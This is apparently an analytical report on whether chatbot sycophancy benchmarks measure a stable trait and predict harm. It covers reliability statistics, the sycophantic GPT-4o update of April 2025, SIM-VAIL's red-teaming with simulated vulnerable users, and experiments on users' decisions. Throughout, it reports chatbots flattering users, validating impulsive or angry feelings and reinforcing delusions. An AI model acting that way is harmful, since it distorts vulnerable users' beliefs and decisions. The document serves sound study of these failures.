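Celebi and colleagues report correlations below 0.3 between Syco-bench's subtests, which suggests that the benchmark measures several things. The subtests could still all measure one trait if they were very noisy. By Spearman's formula, the correlation between two equally reliable measures of the same trait equals their reliability, so correlations below 0.3 would mean that error makes up more than 70% of the variation in each subtest. In that case, the subtests would be too noisy to use alone.

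GPT-5 got very different results on two tests of sycophancy. Celebi and colleagues gave 22 models multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-5 adopted the false answer only 4% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4. However, Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. They suggest that training a model to withstand explicit challenges on facts may not make its social and emotional replies less sycophantic. A test of facts may also partly measure knowledge. The smallest model that Celebi and colleagues tested adopted 94% of the false answers, but it had also got most of the questions wrong when they were asked plainly.

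Researchers don't agree on what sycophancy is. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours studied by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with a factual error, but only five covered putting the user's comfort first, for example by reassuring them or withholding criticism. That behaviour is closer to what worries people about chatbots and vulnerable users.

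They then asked 106 experts to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were. Although 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was just 0.184. The reliability of the group's average was 0.960, which sounds like consensus but mostly reflects the size of the group. The standard formula for averaging k raters is

reliability of average = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁),

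where r₁ is the reliability of one rater. With r₁ = 0.184 and k = 106, it gives 0.960. With three raters, a common number in this field, it gives 0.40, and it takes 18 to reach 0.8. The experts were rating short descriptions of behaviour, so they might agree more about actual replies. They did agree fairly well that siding with a user's views is sycophantic, whether openly or subtly. They were divided over deference and softened criticism, which they rated close to neutral on average.

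Some lawmakers define sycophancy by its effects instead. A California bill, SB 1119, defines a chatbot as excessively sycophantic if its behaviour is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Nobody can apply that definition just by reading replies, because they would also need to know which replies impair people's decisions.

### Evidence from 56 benchmarks

Other safety tests have the same problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Tests of one concept have what psychologists call convergent validity if they rank models similarly, and discriminant validity if they also agree with one another more than with tests of other concepts. The study grouped the benchmarks into four capability concepts, such as reasoning, and seven safety concepts, such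 as refusal and bias. Sycophancy was not one of the seven, so the study is evidence about sycophancy tests only by analogy.

In one study, capability tests of the same concept ranked models consistently, but safety tests often didn't, even after the researchers excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Many correlations between tests of the same safety concept, whether refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content, were close to zero or negative. Some tests also seemed to measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a bias test, includes questions such as which of two people who go to the gym together is strong, where the right answer is that one can't tell. Its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, perhaps because a model can get such a question wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

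Scoring format also predicted whether two tests would rank models alike. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers compared the effect of sharing a format with that of sharing a concept. When they distinguished three formats, both predicted agreement, but the coefficient for format was about twice as large (0.28 versus 0.14). When they distinguished only between tests with an automated judge and all others, the coefficient for format was 0.53 and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. ELEPHANT and FIGS both use automated judges, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* can use them too. Two such tests could therefore agree because their judges score in similar ways, not because the models have a stable trait.

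### How stable a score is

Scores on a single test can be quite repeatable. In each conversation of the FIGS test, a simulated user sends the model five messages and presses it for a particular answer. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran the test on three models, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure changed by only 3–5 percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

But small changes to the test or the product can shift the score a lot. In the standard version, failure rates on the 390 sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Pulipaka and colleagues changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell the models to prioritise accuracy, Gemini's rate fell to 7.4%. That 57-point drop is larger than the 38-point gap between the best and worst of the eight models. A developer who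 tests a model under one system prompt and sells it under another may therefore learn little about the product from the score.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that models' tendency to give way also changed with details of the prompt template, such as the position of an instruction about output format. It also found that whether a rebuttal named a target answer explained most of a difference that SycEval had attributed to the rebuttal's timing. The models still gave way at every strength of rebuttal, so the tendency is real, but such details can determine which model looks worse.

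### Warmth and sycophancy

If warmth and sycophancy always rose and fell together, developers could measure one and infer the other. In two samples of almost 300 people each, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more agreeable (correlations of 0.47 and 0.26) and more empathetic (0.32 and 0.24). The same people gave both ratings after reading one conversation, so their general impression of the chatbot may explain some of these correlations. The link also depends on the kind of sycophancy. Excitement correlated with empathy at 0.45 in both samples, whereas obsequiousness had no significant correlation with it.

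Ye and colleagues report that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* adds that the effect was stronger when users expressed vulnerability. Training for warmth may therefore do the most harm in conversations where users especially need an honest answer.

Making models less sycophantic can also make them colder. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to prioritise accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the user properly in 25.5% of the 110 scenarios that test this, up from 0.9%. They call this the "paternalism trap", in which a chatbot has the facts right but ignores or dismisses what the user has shared. But another of their prompts, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models they tried, without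 making them colder. They tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

A personality rating can't replace a sycophancy score, because one model can be warmer than another without being much more sycophantic. On their standard settings, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same rate of sycophantic failures, 26.2% and 27.4%, but Astra was warmer. It failed to acknowledge users properly in 0.9% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 26.4% for Grok.

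### What agreement between judges means

Studies often defend a rating by reporting how often two judges agree. The percentage can mislead, because judges who flag few replies will agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each judge flagged replies at random but at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

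Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval's procedure on 400 questions and had two language models grade the same answers. The procedure flagged 93 exchanges as sycophantic using GPT-4o's grades and 40 using Gemini 3.8 Flash's, with 29 flagged under both. The two sets of grades led to the same result in 325 of 400 exchanges, or 81%, mostly because neither led to a flag in 296 of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 71%, so kappa is (0.8125 − 0.714) / (1 − 0.714), or about 0.34.

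By comparison, ELEPHANT's automated judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on every measure, with a kappa of at least 0.65. The percentage is barely higher, but chance agreement was only 50% because Cheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of replies that the judge had and had not flagged.

The problem is worse when dangerous replies are rare, as they may be in mental health conversations. Suppose two clinicians each flag 50 of 1,000 replies as dangerous, but they flag only 20 of the same replies. They agree on 94% of all replies, but kappa is 0.37. Each clinician passed 30 of the 50 replies that the other flagged. A developer would get a very different list of conversations to fix depending on which clinician they relied on.

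The 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is also hard to interpret without knowing how often they approved of replies. At 74% agreement, the middle of that range, kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician approved of half the replies, but 0.19 if each approved of 80%. When experts disagree this much, an automated judge that closely matches one of them will often contradict another.

The FIGS judge agreed with human labels on sycophancy about as well as human labellers agreed with one another. The labels used a four-point scale, and agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the judge and the human labels was 0.75 in one set of conversations and 0.63 in a held-out set, compared with 0.60 among human labellers. This is a respectable result, but the conversations concerned everyday disputes, not psychosis.

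### Why a mixed score could still predict harm

A score can be useful without measuring a single trait. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition that need not correlate. A sycophancy score could likewise combine agreement, flattery and excessive validation, and predict harm because each adds some information about the risk.

Low correlations between subtests can make their sum a better predictor of harm. Suppose that each of four subtests correlates with a later harm at 0.2. If the subtests don't correlate with one another, their sum correlates with the harm at 0.4, because each adds new information. If they all measure exactly the same thing, the sum still correlates at only 0.2. But adding subtests unrelated to the harm makes prediction worse. If only one of four uncorrelated subtests is linked to the harm, adding the other three lowers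 the correlation from 0.2 to 0.1. The low correlations within Syco-bench are compatible with either case, and only outcome data could show which one applies.

To show that a combined score works, researchers would need to fix the weight of each part in advance, or estimate the weights on one group of users and test them on another. The score would have to predict an independently measured outcome better than its best single part does, and better than what researchers already knew about the users at the start. Comparing commercial models would not be enough. With eleven models, four subtests with freely fitted weights would explain 40% of the differences in harm on average, even if the subtest scores were random.

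A developer might not learn what to fix even from a mixed score that passed this test. Rathje and colleagues, whose experiments Ye and colleagues summarise, separated validating language from one-sided facts and found that validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A developer could therefore lower the total score by removing compliments without reducing the effect on attitudes.

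## Whether laboratory behaviour carries over to deployed chatbots

The second premise is that a model behaves with real users as it did in testing. One reason to doubt this is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which passed OpenAI's checks but then flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

### An update that passed its tests

Before the release, OpenAI ran the updated model on stored sets of prompts that covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test comparing thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were favourable. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its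 release process and had not explicitly told the testers to look for sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly dealt with malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account in May, OpenAI added that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

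This case shows that good results on other measures, including users' approval, are poor evidence that a model isn't sycophantic. It doesn't show that sycophancy scores fail to carry over to real use, because OpenAI had no such score. The testers' impressions look accurate in hindsight, but OpenAI wrote its account because this launch went wrong. Judging how far to trust such impressions would also require counting the launches at which testers felt uneasy and nothing happened. Both accounts describe the chatbot's replies but give no figures on what happened to the people who received them.

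### How SIM-VAIL works

OpenAI did not test for the problem that appeared. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for it in the users most likely to suffer from it. The test is called SIM-VAIL, after the "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops" it is designed to detect. In such a loop, replies that would support most people reinforce a particular user's problem. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), for example, might ask whether something is contaminated, feel better when the chatbot says no, and soon need to ask again.

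The test has four steps.

1. The researchers define 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six intentions. A user may want a belief confirmed, support for a risky action, reassurance that allows them to avoid something, a close bond with the chatbot, agreement that their symptoms are minor, or admiration for an extreme state of mind.
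2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, plays each user. Its instructions are to stay in character and to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure without asking for anything openly forbidden. In one scenario from the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, a manic user presents sleeplessness and impulsive risks as proof of genius and invites the chatbot to agree.
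3. Each simulated user talks to nine chatbots, three times each, which makes 30 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations. A conversation ends after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the user decides that the chatbot has failed. A turn is one message and one reply, and the median conversation had eight.
4. Automated judges rate every reply and every whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions related to mental health. These include sycophancy, reinforcement of distorted beliefs, encouragement of dependence and failure to respond to signs of self-harm. The main results use an overall rating of "concerning behaviour".

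### What changes the score

Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, and it increased fastest with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Some chatbots went wrong after the first turn and did not recover, others got gradually worse, and some recovered. A test that scores only the first reply would miss much of this. However, the simulated users were trying to bring about a failure, so part of the increase may reflect their persistence, whereas real users may change the subject or close the window.

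Weilnhammer and colleagues ran two experiments on 482 of the conversations, starting from the first reply that scored 7 or more. When they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version, the chatbot's reply became much less concerning. When they replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies were also safer, by an estimated 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The chatbot's behaviour therefore depends on both the user's last message and its own earlier replies, so it will behave differently with real people if they write differently from the simulated users.

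Scores were also highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, lower for those with depression or insecure attachment, and lowest for those with OCD. Replies were worst when users wanted admiration for an extreme state, a bond with the chatbot or help with a risky action. Simulated users without a mental health problem got better replies than the vulnerable ones, even when they had the same six intentions.

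A chatbot's average in deployment therefore depends on who uses it. If w_p is the share of conversations that come from users of type p, and s_p is the chatbot's score with them, then

deployed score = sum over all types of (w_p × s_p).

SIM-VAIL gives all 30 user types equal weight, but no real product has such a mix of users. For example, chatbot A might score 2 (lower is better) with anxious users who want reassurance and 8 with manic users, while chatbot B scores 4 with both. With equal numbers of each, A averages 5 and looks worse than B. If 90% of users are anxious and 10% are manic, A averages 2.6 and looks better. Such a reversal is most likely among chatbots whose behaviour varies a lot between users. In SIM-VAIL, these included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and both Gemini models.

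The top and bottom of the ranking depend less on the mix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently safe, averaging 1.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. GPT-5 came second with 3.02. Newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI, the developer of Grok.

In the original audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users and another Claude model judged the conversations, so Weilnhammer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02. They conclude that its lead did not come from using models of the same family. But the two scores aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-5's comes from the original audit, with Claude models in both roles. Better support comes from a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which rescored the original conversations. Its scores correlated with the Claude judge's at 0.91.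 The researchers also found that judges were not generally more lenient towards models from their own company, though they were more lenient towards replies written by the same model.

### What "clinically validated" establishes

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) relies largely on a study that the researchers added during peer review. In the February version, they had checked their judge against only one psychiatrist, the lead author. A reviewer objected that the conclusions weren't persuasive without human validation, and the editors asked for more experts (*Peer Review File*). The researchers then recruited 27 doctors, who rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied or what score the judge had given.

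The judge's ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of individual doctors, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. Spearman's formula puts the judge's correlation with the average rating of a very large group of doctors, whose individual quirks would cancel out, at roughly 0.77 (0.49 / √0.41). That is good enough for comparing models across many conversations.

Three features of the study limit what this agreement means. The doctors' instructions and the judge's criteria listed much the same behaviours as concerning, such as romanticising symptoms or encouraging dependence, so the agreement doesn't show whether those behaviours are what harms people. Most of the doctors did not disclose a specialty, and those who did were mainly general practitioners. The researchers chose 31 to 47 exchanges from each of the ten levels of the judge's scale. Ordinary conversations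 probably contain far fewer replies at the dangerous end, and the correlation would be lower across that narrower range.

The doctors also rated how realistic the simulated users' messages were, giving 80% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 and calling only 1% clearly artificial. But realistic messages can still be rare, and the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against reading the results as estimates of how often concerning exchanges occur in ordinary use. Weilnhammer and colleagues say they designed SIM-VAIL to compare models, not to predict what will happen to individuals. The study had no real users, so it couldn't test whether higher scores lead to more harm.

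### The same model in two places

SIM-VAIL reached its nine models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model and get text back. Most people instead use a website or an app, where the company may add a system prompt, safety filters and memory of past conversations. Nearly all automated tests use the API because it is quick and cheap.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 give the same results through the API as on the ChatGPT website. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, possible mania or psychosis, strange theories and the inner life of chatbots. In one, the writer has slept two hours, believes the building's lifts are stopping where he thinks they will, and asks for a plan for the day. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting, easily led user. The researchers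 ran each opening with both models in both settings, for 56 conversations of 20 turns each. On the website, research assistants pasted in every message by hand.

Two research assistants marked every instance in each reply of four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushback, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total strength per reply.

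| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. The difference of 5.3 in harmful behaviour is more than two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For GPT-5, the difference was only 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o on both interfaces, but harmful behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API and 3.3 on the website, so testing only through the API would have overstated the improvement on the website.

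Sycophancy scores hardly changed between interfaces, but reinforcement of delusions, the more dangerous behaviour, nearly halved when GPT-4o was tested on the website instead of through the API. A sycophancy score can therefore carry over well even when related behaviours do not.

The audit is small, and its grades are noisy. The two assistants' grades for sycophancy correlated at only 0.21, and their grades for harmful advice at 0.09. An assistant who pasted messages into the website also knew which model they were grading. Still, the overall pattern was the same with either assistant's grades and with GPT-5 as an automated judge.

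Kirgis and colleagues can't say which part of the website caused the difference. It may be a router that OpenAI announced in 2025, which can pass sensitive conversations to a different model. They found no sign that the router operates for GPT-4o queries sent through the API. If the router is the cause, some users who chose GPT-4o on the website may have got their most important replies from a different model.

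### Why the gap threatens prediction

Tests through the API may rank models incorrectly, because moving to the website changed the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 by different proportions. If every model became 40% less harmful on the website, the ranking would stay the same. But a third model that scored 3.5 for harmful behaviour through the API, and improved by the same proportion as GPT-4o, would score about 2.0 on the website. It would look worse than GPT-5 through the API, where GPT-5 scored 1.95, and slightly better on the website, where GPT-5 scored 2.26. GPT-4o and GPT-5 kept their order only because their scores were so far apart.

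Even a uniform shift would bias an estimate of how many people are harmed, because that estimate depends on the share of bad replies users actually receive.

A difference between a chatbot's behaviour in testing and in deployment weakens the correlation between test scores and harm, much as measurement error does. Suppose that models' test scores correlate at 0.6 with their behaviour in deployment, that this behaviour correlates at 0.5 with harm, and that the test has no other connection with harm. The test scores then correlate with harm at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Researchers who found that correlation might conclude that the chatbots' behaviour has only a weak effect on users, when much of the weakness came from the difference between testing and deployment.

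### What a score refers to

A name like "GPT-4o" covers many versions. OpenAI released five major updates to the model in its first year and says it did not proactively announce the sycophantic one. Someone who used ChatGPT every day during the last week of April 2025 would have used the earlier version, the sycophantic update, the same update with a corrected system prompt, and then the earlier version again. Emotional dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so researchers who study it would have to work out which versions each person used and for how long. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, so its scores describe a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose.

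Models accessed through the API can also change without notice. In August 2025, Spiral-Bench, the test that Kirgis and colleagues adapted, was run through the API with the same 14 openings. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In October, it showed far more protective than harmful behaviour, though the API model name and the automated judge were the same. GPT-4o's results had barely changed, so a difference in method probably wasn't the cause. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API name used for GPT-5 points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so a score without a date could refer to either version.

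Changing the system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour even when the model stays the same. This happened in the FIGS test and on the Sunday night before OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o. Developers can rewrite system prompts within hours, and users can add their own instructions.

Memory may make a chatbot more sycophantic towards people it has talked to before. OpenAI says that memory has worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. Neither audit tested this, because SIM-VAIL started every conversation afresh and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next. This omission probably matters, because a memory feature supplies the kind of user profile that made models more sycophantic in the work of Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

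Conversation length also affects comparisons. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about equally likely to reinforce delusions and escalate in the first few turns, and differed sharply only in the second half, so a five-turn test could have missed most of GPT-5's improvement. The gap between GPT-4o's two interfaces was wide at the start, but for the same two behaviours it had closed after about 15 turns.

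Averages over a whole conversation can also hide differences in timing. On the website, both models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation continued. A user who is losing touch with reality probably needs the suggestion more at turn 18 than at turn 4. Twenty turns is also short compared with the worst known cases. One of SIM-VAIL's reviewers pointed out that some users in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

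### Scores from real conversations

A developer can avoid many of these problems by scoring users' real conversations. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000, and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. An automated judge then checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly (Anthropic, quoted in Willison 2026). It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

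These figures come from real use, so they reflect the system prompts, memory features and mix of people that tests leave out. The rate also varies by topic, so a test made up of questions about relationships would give nearly three times the average rate, even if it copied real messages word for word.

SIM-VAIL, a psychiatric stress test, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an almost perfect score, but a few months later Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of real conversations about relationships. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they may involve different versions of Claude, and a reply that takes the user's side in a quarrel can be sycophantic without being clinically dangerous. But a good score on this kind of test doesn't show that a chatbot will give frank advice about ordinary relationship problems.

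Anthropic later wrote new training data for guidance conversations, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. That comparison needs more caution than the 9% figure. If each model's rate came from its own live traffic, people using the newer model may have asked different questions. If both models answered the same prompts, the halving was measured in a test rather than in live use.

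OpenAI's best-known figure for GPT-5 is a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. The percentages alone don't show whether the replies came from users' conversations or from test prompts, so it is safest to treat them as a test result. If the prompts were meant to provoke sycophancy, 14.5% could correspond to almost any rate in ordinary use. The direction of the change has some independent support, since GPT-5's sycophancy score in the website conversations of Kirgis and colleagues was 53% lower than GPT-4o's, compared with a fall of at least 59% in OpenAI's figures. However, Kirgis and colleagues report that GPT-5 still averaged almost one sycophantic behaviour per reply under the pressure of those conversations, much more than a rate below 6% would suggest.

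Sending old conversations to a new model gives a fair comparison with the old model only for the opening message. After that, the user was responding to the old model, and SIM-VAIL's experiments suggest that a chatbot's replies depend heavily on what the user has just written. An A/B test avoids this problem because similar groups of people talk to each version and respond to what it says. OpenAI ran one in April 2025. If it had also scored those conversations for sycophancy, it could have compared the two versions' sycophancy in real use before the release.

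## Bad decisions and distorted judgement

The third premise is that a chatbot's replies change what its users do. Even a perfect record of the replies would not show whether this is true. It is easiest to test with decisions, because most people have had a quarrel they could discuss with a chatbot, and researchers can study quarrels without putting anyone in serious danger.

### Judging a decision without hindsight

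Judging chatbots by how their users' decisions turn out can put the blame on the wrong chatbot. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about leaving a steady job for a young company. He learns the risks, decides that he cares more about interesting work than about security, and takes the job, but the company fails six months later. Suppose also that a woman puts her savings into her brother's café because another chatbot assured her that the café couldn't fail, and it does well. The first chatbot would get the blame, although the second gave the bad advice. Average results can still show whether a chatbot does harm if researchers assign large groups at random, because luck evens out between the groups, but they can't show which decisions were bad.

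*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, counts a conversation as harmful if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, leads the user to value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads to actions that don't fit their values. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister over who looks after their mother. A chatbot might convince her, wrongly, that her sister is after the inheritance. It might persuade her that winning the argument matters most, when she has always cared more about keeping the family together. Or it might draft a cold message that she sends even though it doesn't express what she feels. Each of these faults is present when she decides, so the definition doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. But applying it requires knowing the facts and what she values, and a chat log seldom contains either.

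Her intentions, actions and regrets may also differ. She may say after the chat that she won't apologise, then ring her sister the next day anyway. If she doesn't ring, she may or may not regret it. Regret is better evidence of a bad decision than intention is, but it reintroduces the problem of hindsight, since she might regret a fair message only because her sister took it badly. Measuring regret also misses people who never find out that they were wrong.

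### What one conversation changes

The best evidence on intentions comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Iyer summarised two of these experiments from an earlier version of the paper.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum that ELEPHANT also uses. In each quarrel, the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had cleared them. The researchers randomly gave each participant either a reply that took the poster's side or one that agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified,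 and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to the paper's earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

Participants then rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of these three ratings measured their willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approving replies than after disapproving ones, with 95% confidence intervals.

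| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral style of reply | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply said to come from a person or from AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

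The live chat is closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. People's average rating of how much they were in the right was about 5.2 with the approving chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. Their average willingness to make amends was about 4.4 and 4.9 respectively, so those who had talked to the approving chatbot still leaned towards doing so. Judging by the widths of the intervals, these differences are about 0.6 and 0.26 standard deviations. In all three experiments, the replies changed people's beliefs about the quarrel more than their intentions, and the effect on their actions may be smaller still.

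The closest measure of real behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the imagined quarrels. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. That is a large difference, but participants were writing to an imaginary person and had nothing to lose by apologising.

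Whether a reply took people's side affected how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, but a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on either. A warmth score would therefore predict this kind of harm poorly, unless warmer models also take the user's side more often. When people were told that a reply came from AI, they trusted it less than one they thought a person had written, but it influenced their judgement about as much.

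### How much of the effect is harm

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the gap between the groups could come from approving replies that made people stubborn, disapproving replies that made them contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral comparison is hard to build because participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. A group that received no advice would have helped separate the two effects.

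The researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels, so nobody in the live chat knew who had been at fault. The disapproving chatbot condemned everyone, including any participants who had behaved well, and those participants may have been right to be less willing to apologise. The live chat therefore shows that a chatbot can change people's judgement, but not that the approving version moved it further from the truth.

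The standard of right and wrong for the imagined quarrels is the forum's verdict, which people dispute. Shaoshuai Meng questioned the study's human baselines in a letter to *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). In their published response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers agree that any single baseline is imperfect. People use a chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor or an assistant, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. The researchers also chose quarrels in which GPT-4o had contradicted the forum. Across 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, the eleven commercial models they tested cleared the writer 51% of the time on average, so a real user in the wrong would get the approving verdict only about half the time.

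Participants answered all the questions straight after reading the replies or finishing the chat, and the researchers report no later follow-up. They then told participants in the live study which version they had talked to, and that its verdict had not been a real judgement of them. A later survey of the same people would therefore have measured the effect of the chat plus a correction. One chat also can't show what months of use would do. Dana Calacci, a researcher who wasn't involved, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. If so, one short chat may understate the effect, although people might also learn to discount a chatbot that always agrees with them.

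### Why the experiments don't rank chatbots

Random assignment makes this good evidence for the third premise, at least for judgements and intentions in the first few minutes. It doesn't show that a benchmark ranks commercial models by how much harm they do. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, but none of those models was nearly as critical as the disapproving chatbot.

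The differences between products could be much smaller than the difference between the experiment's two chatbots. As a rough calculation, suppose that the approving chatbot endorsed users 90% of the time, that the disapproving one never did, and that willingness to repair falls in a straight line as endorsement rises. Switching from the most sycophantic of the eleven models, at 94%, to the least, at 77%, would then raise willingness to repair by 0.49 × 17/90, or about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The true relationship may not be a straight line, and an experiment with only two conditions can't show whether it is. If people mainly need to hear an objection now and then, a model that objects to 23% of what users do could be much better for them than one that objects to 6%.

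The endorsement score also ignores replies that answer the question without explicitly endorsing or rejecting what the user did. On the 3,027 requests for advice, the median model's score was based on only 885 replies. Participants often took neutral replies as approval, so the ignored replies may influence users too. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how often they respond to a bad plan without commenting on it.

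### Signs of harm in real conversations

Evidence about actions has to come from people making real decisions. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used a small model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and then a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also used the larger model to check conversations rated moderate or severe for signs that the distortion had happened.

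The table combines these results with the rounded rates that Anthropic gives in its own summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Rate of severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusional belief or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
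| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were rare, but mild potential for each kind of distortion appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software.

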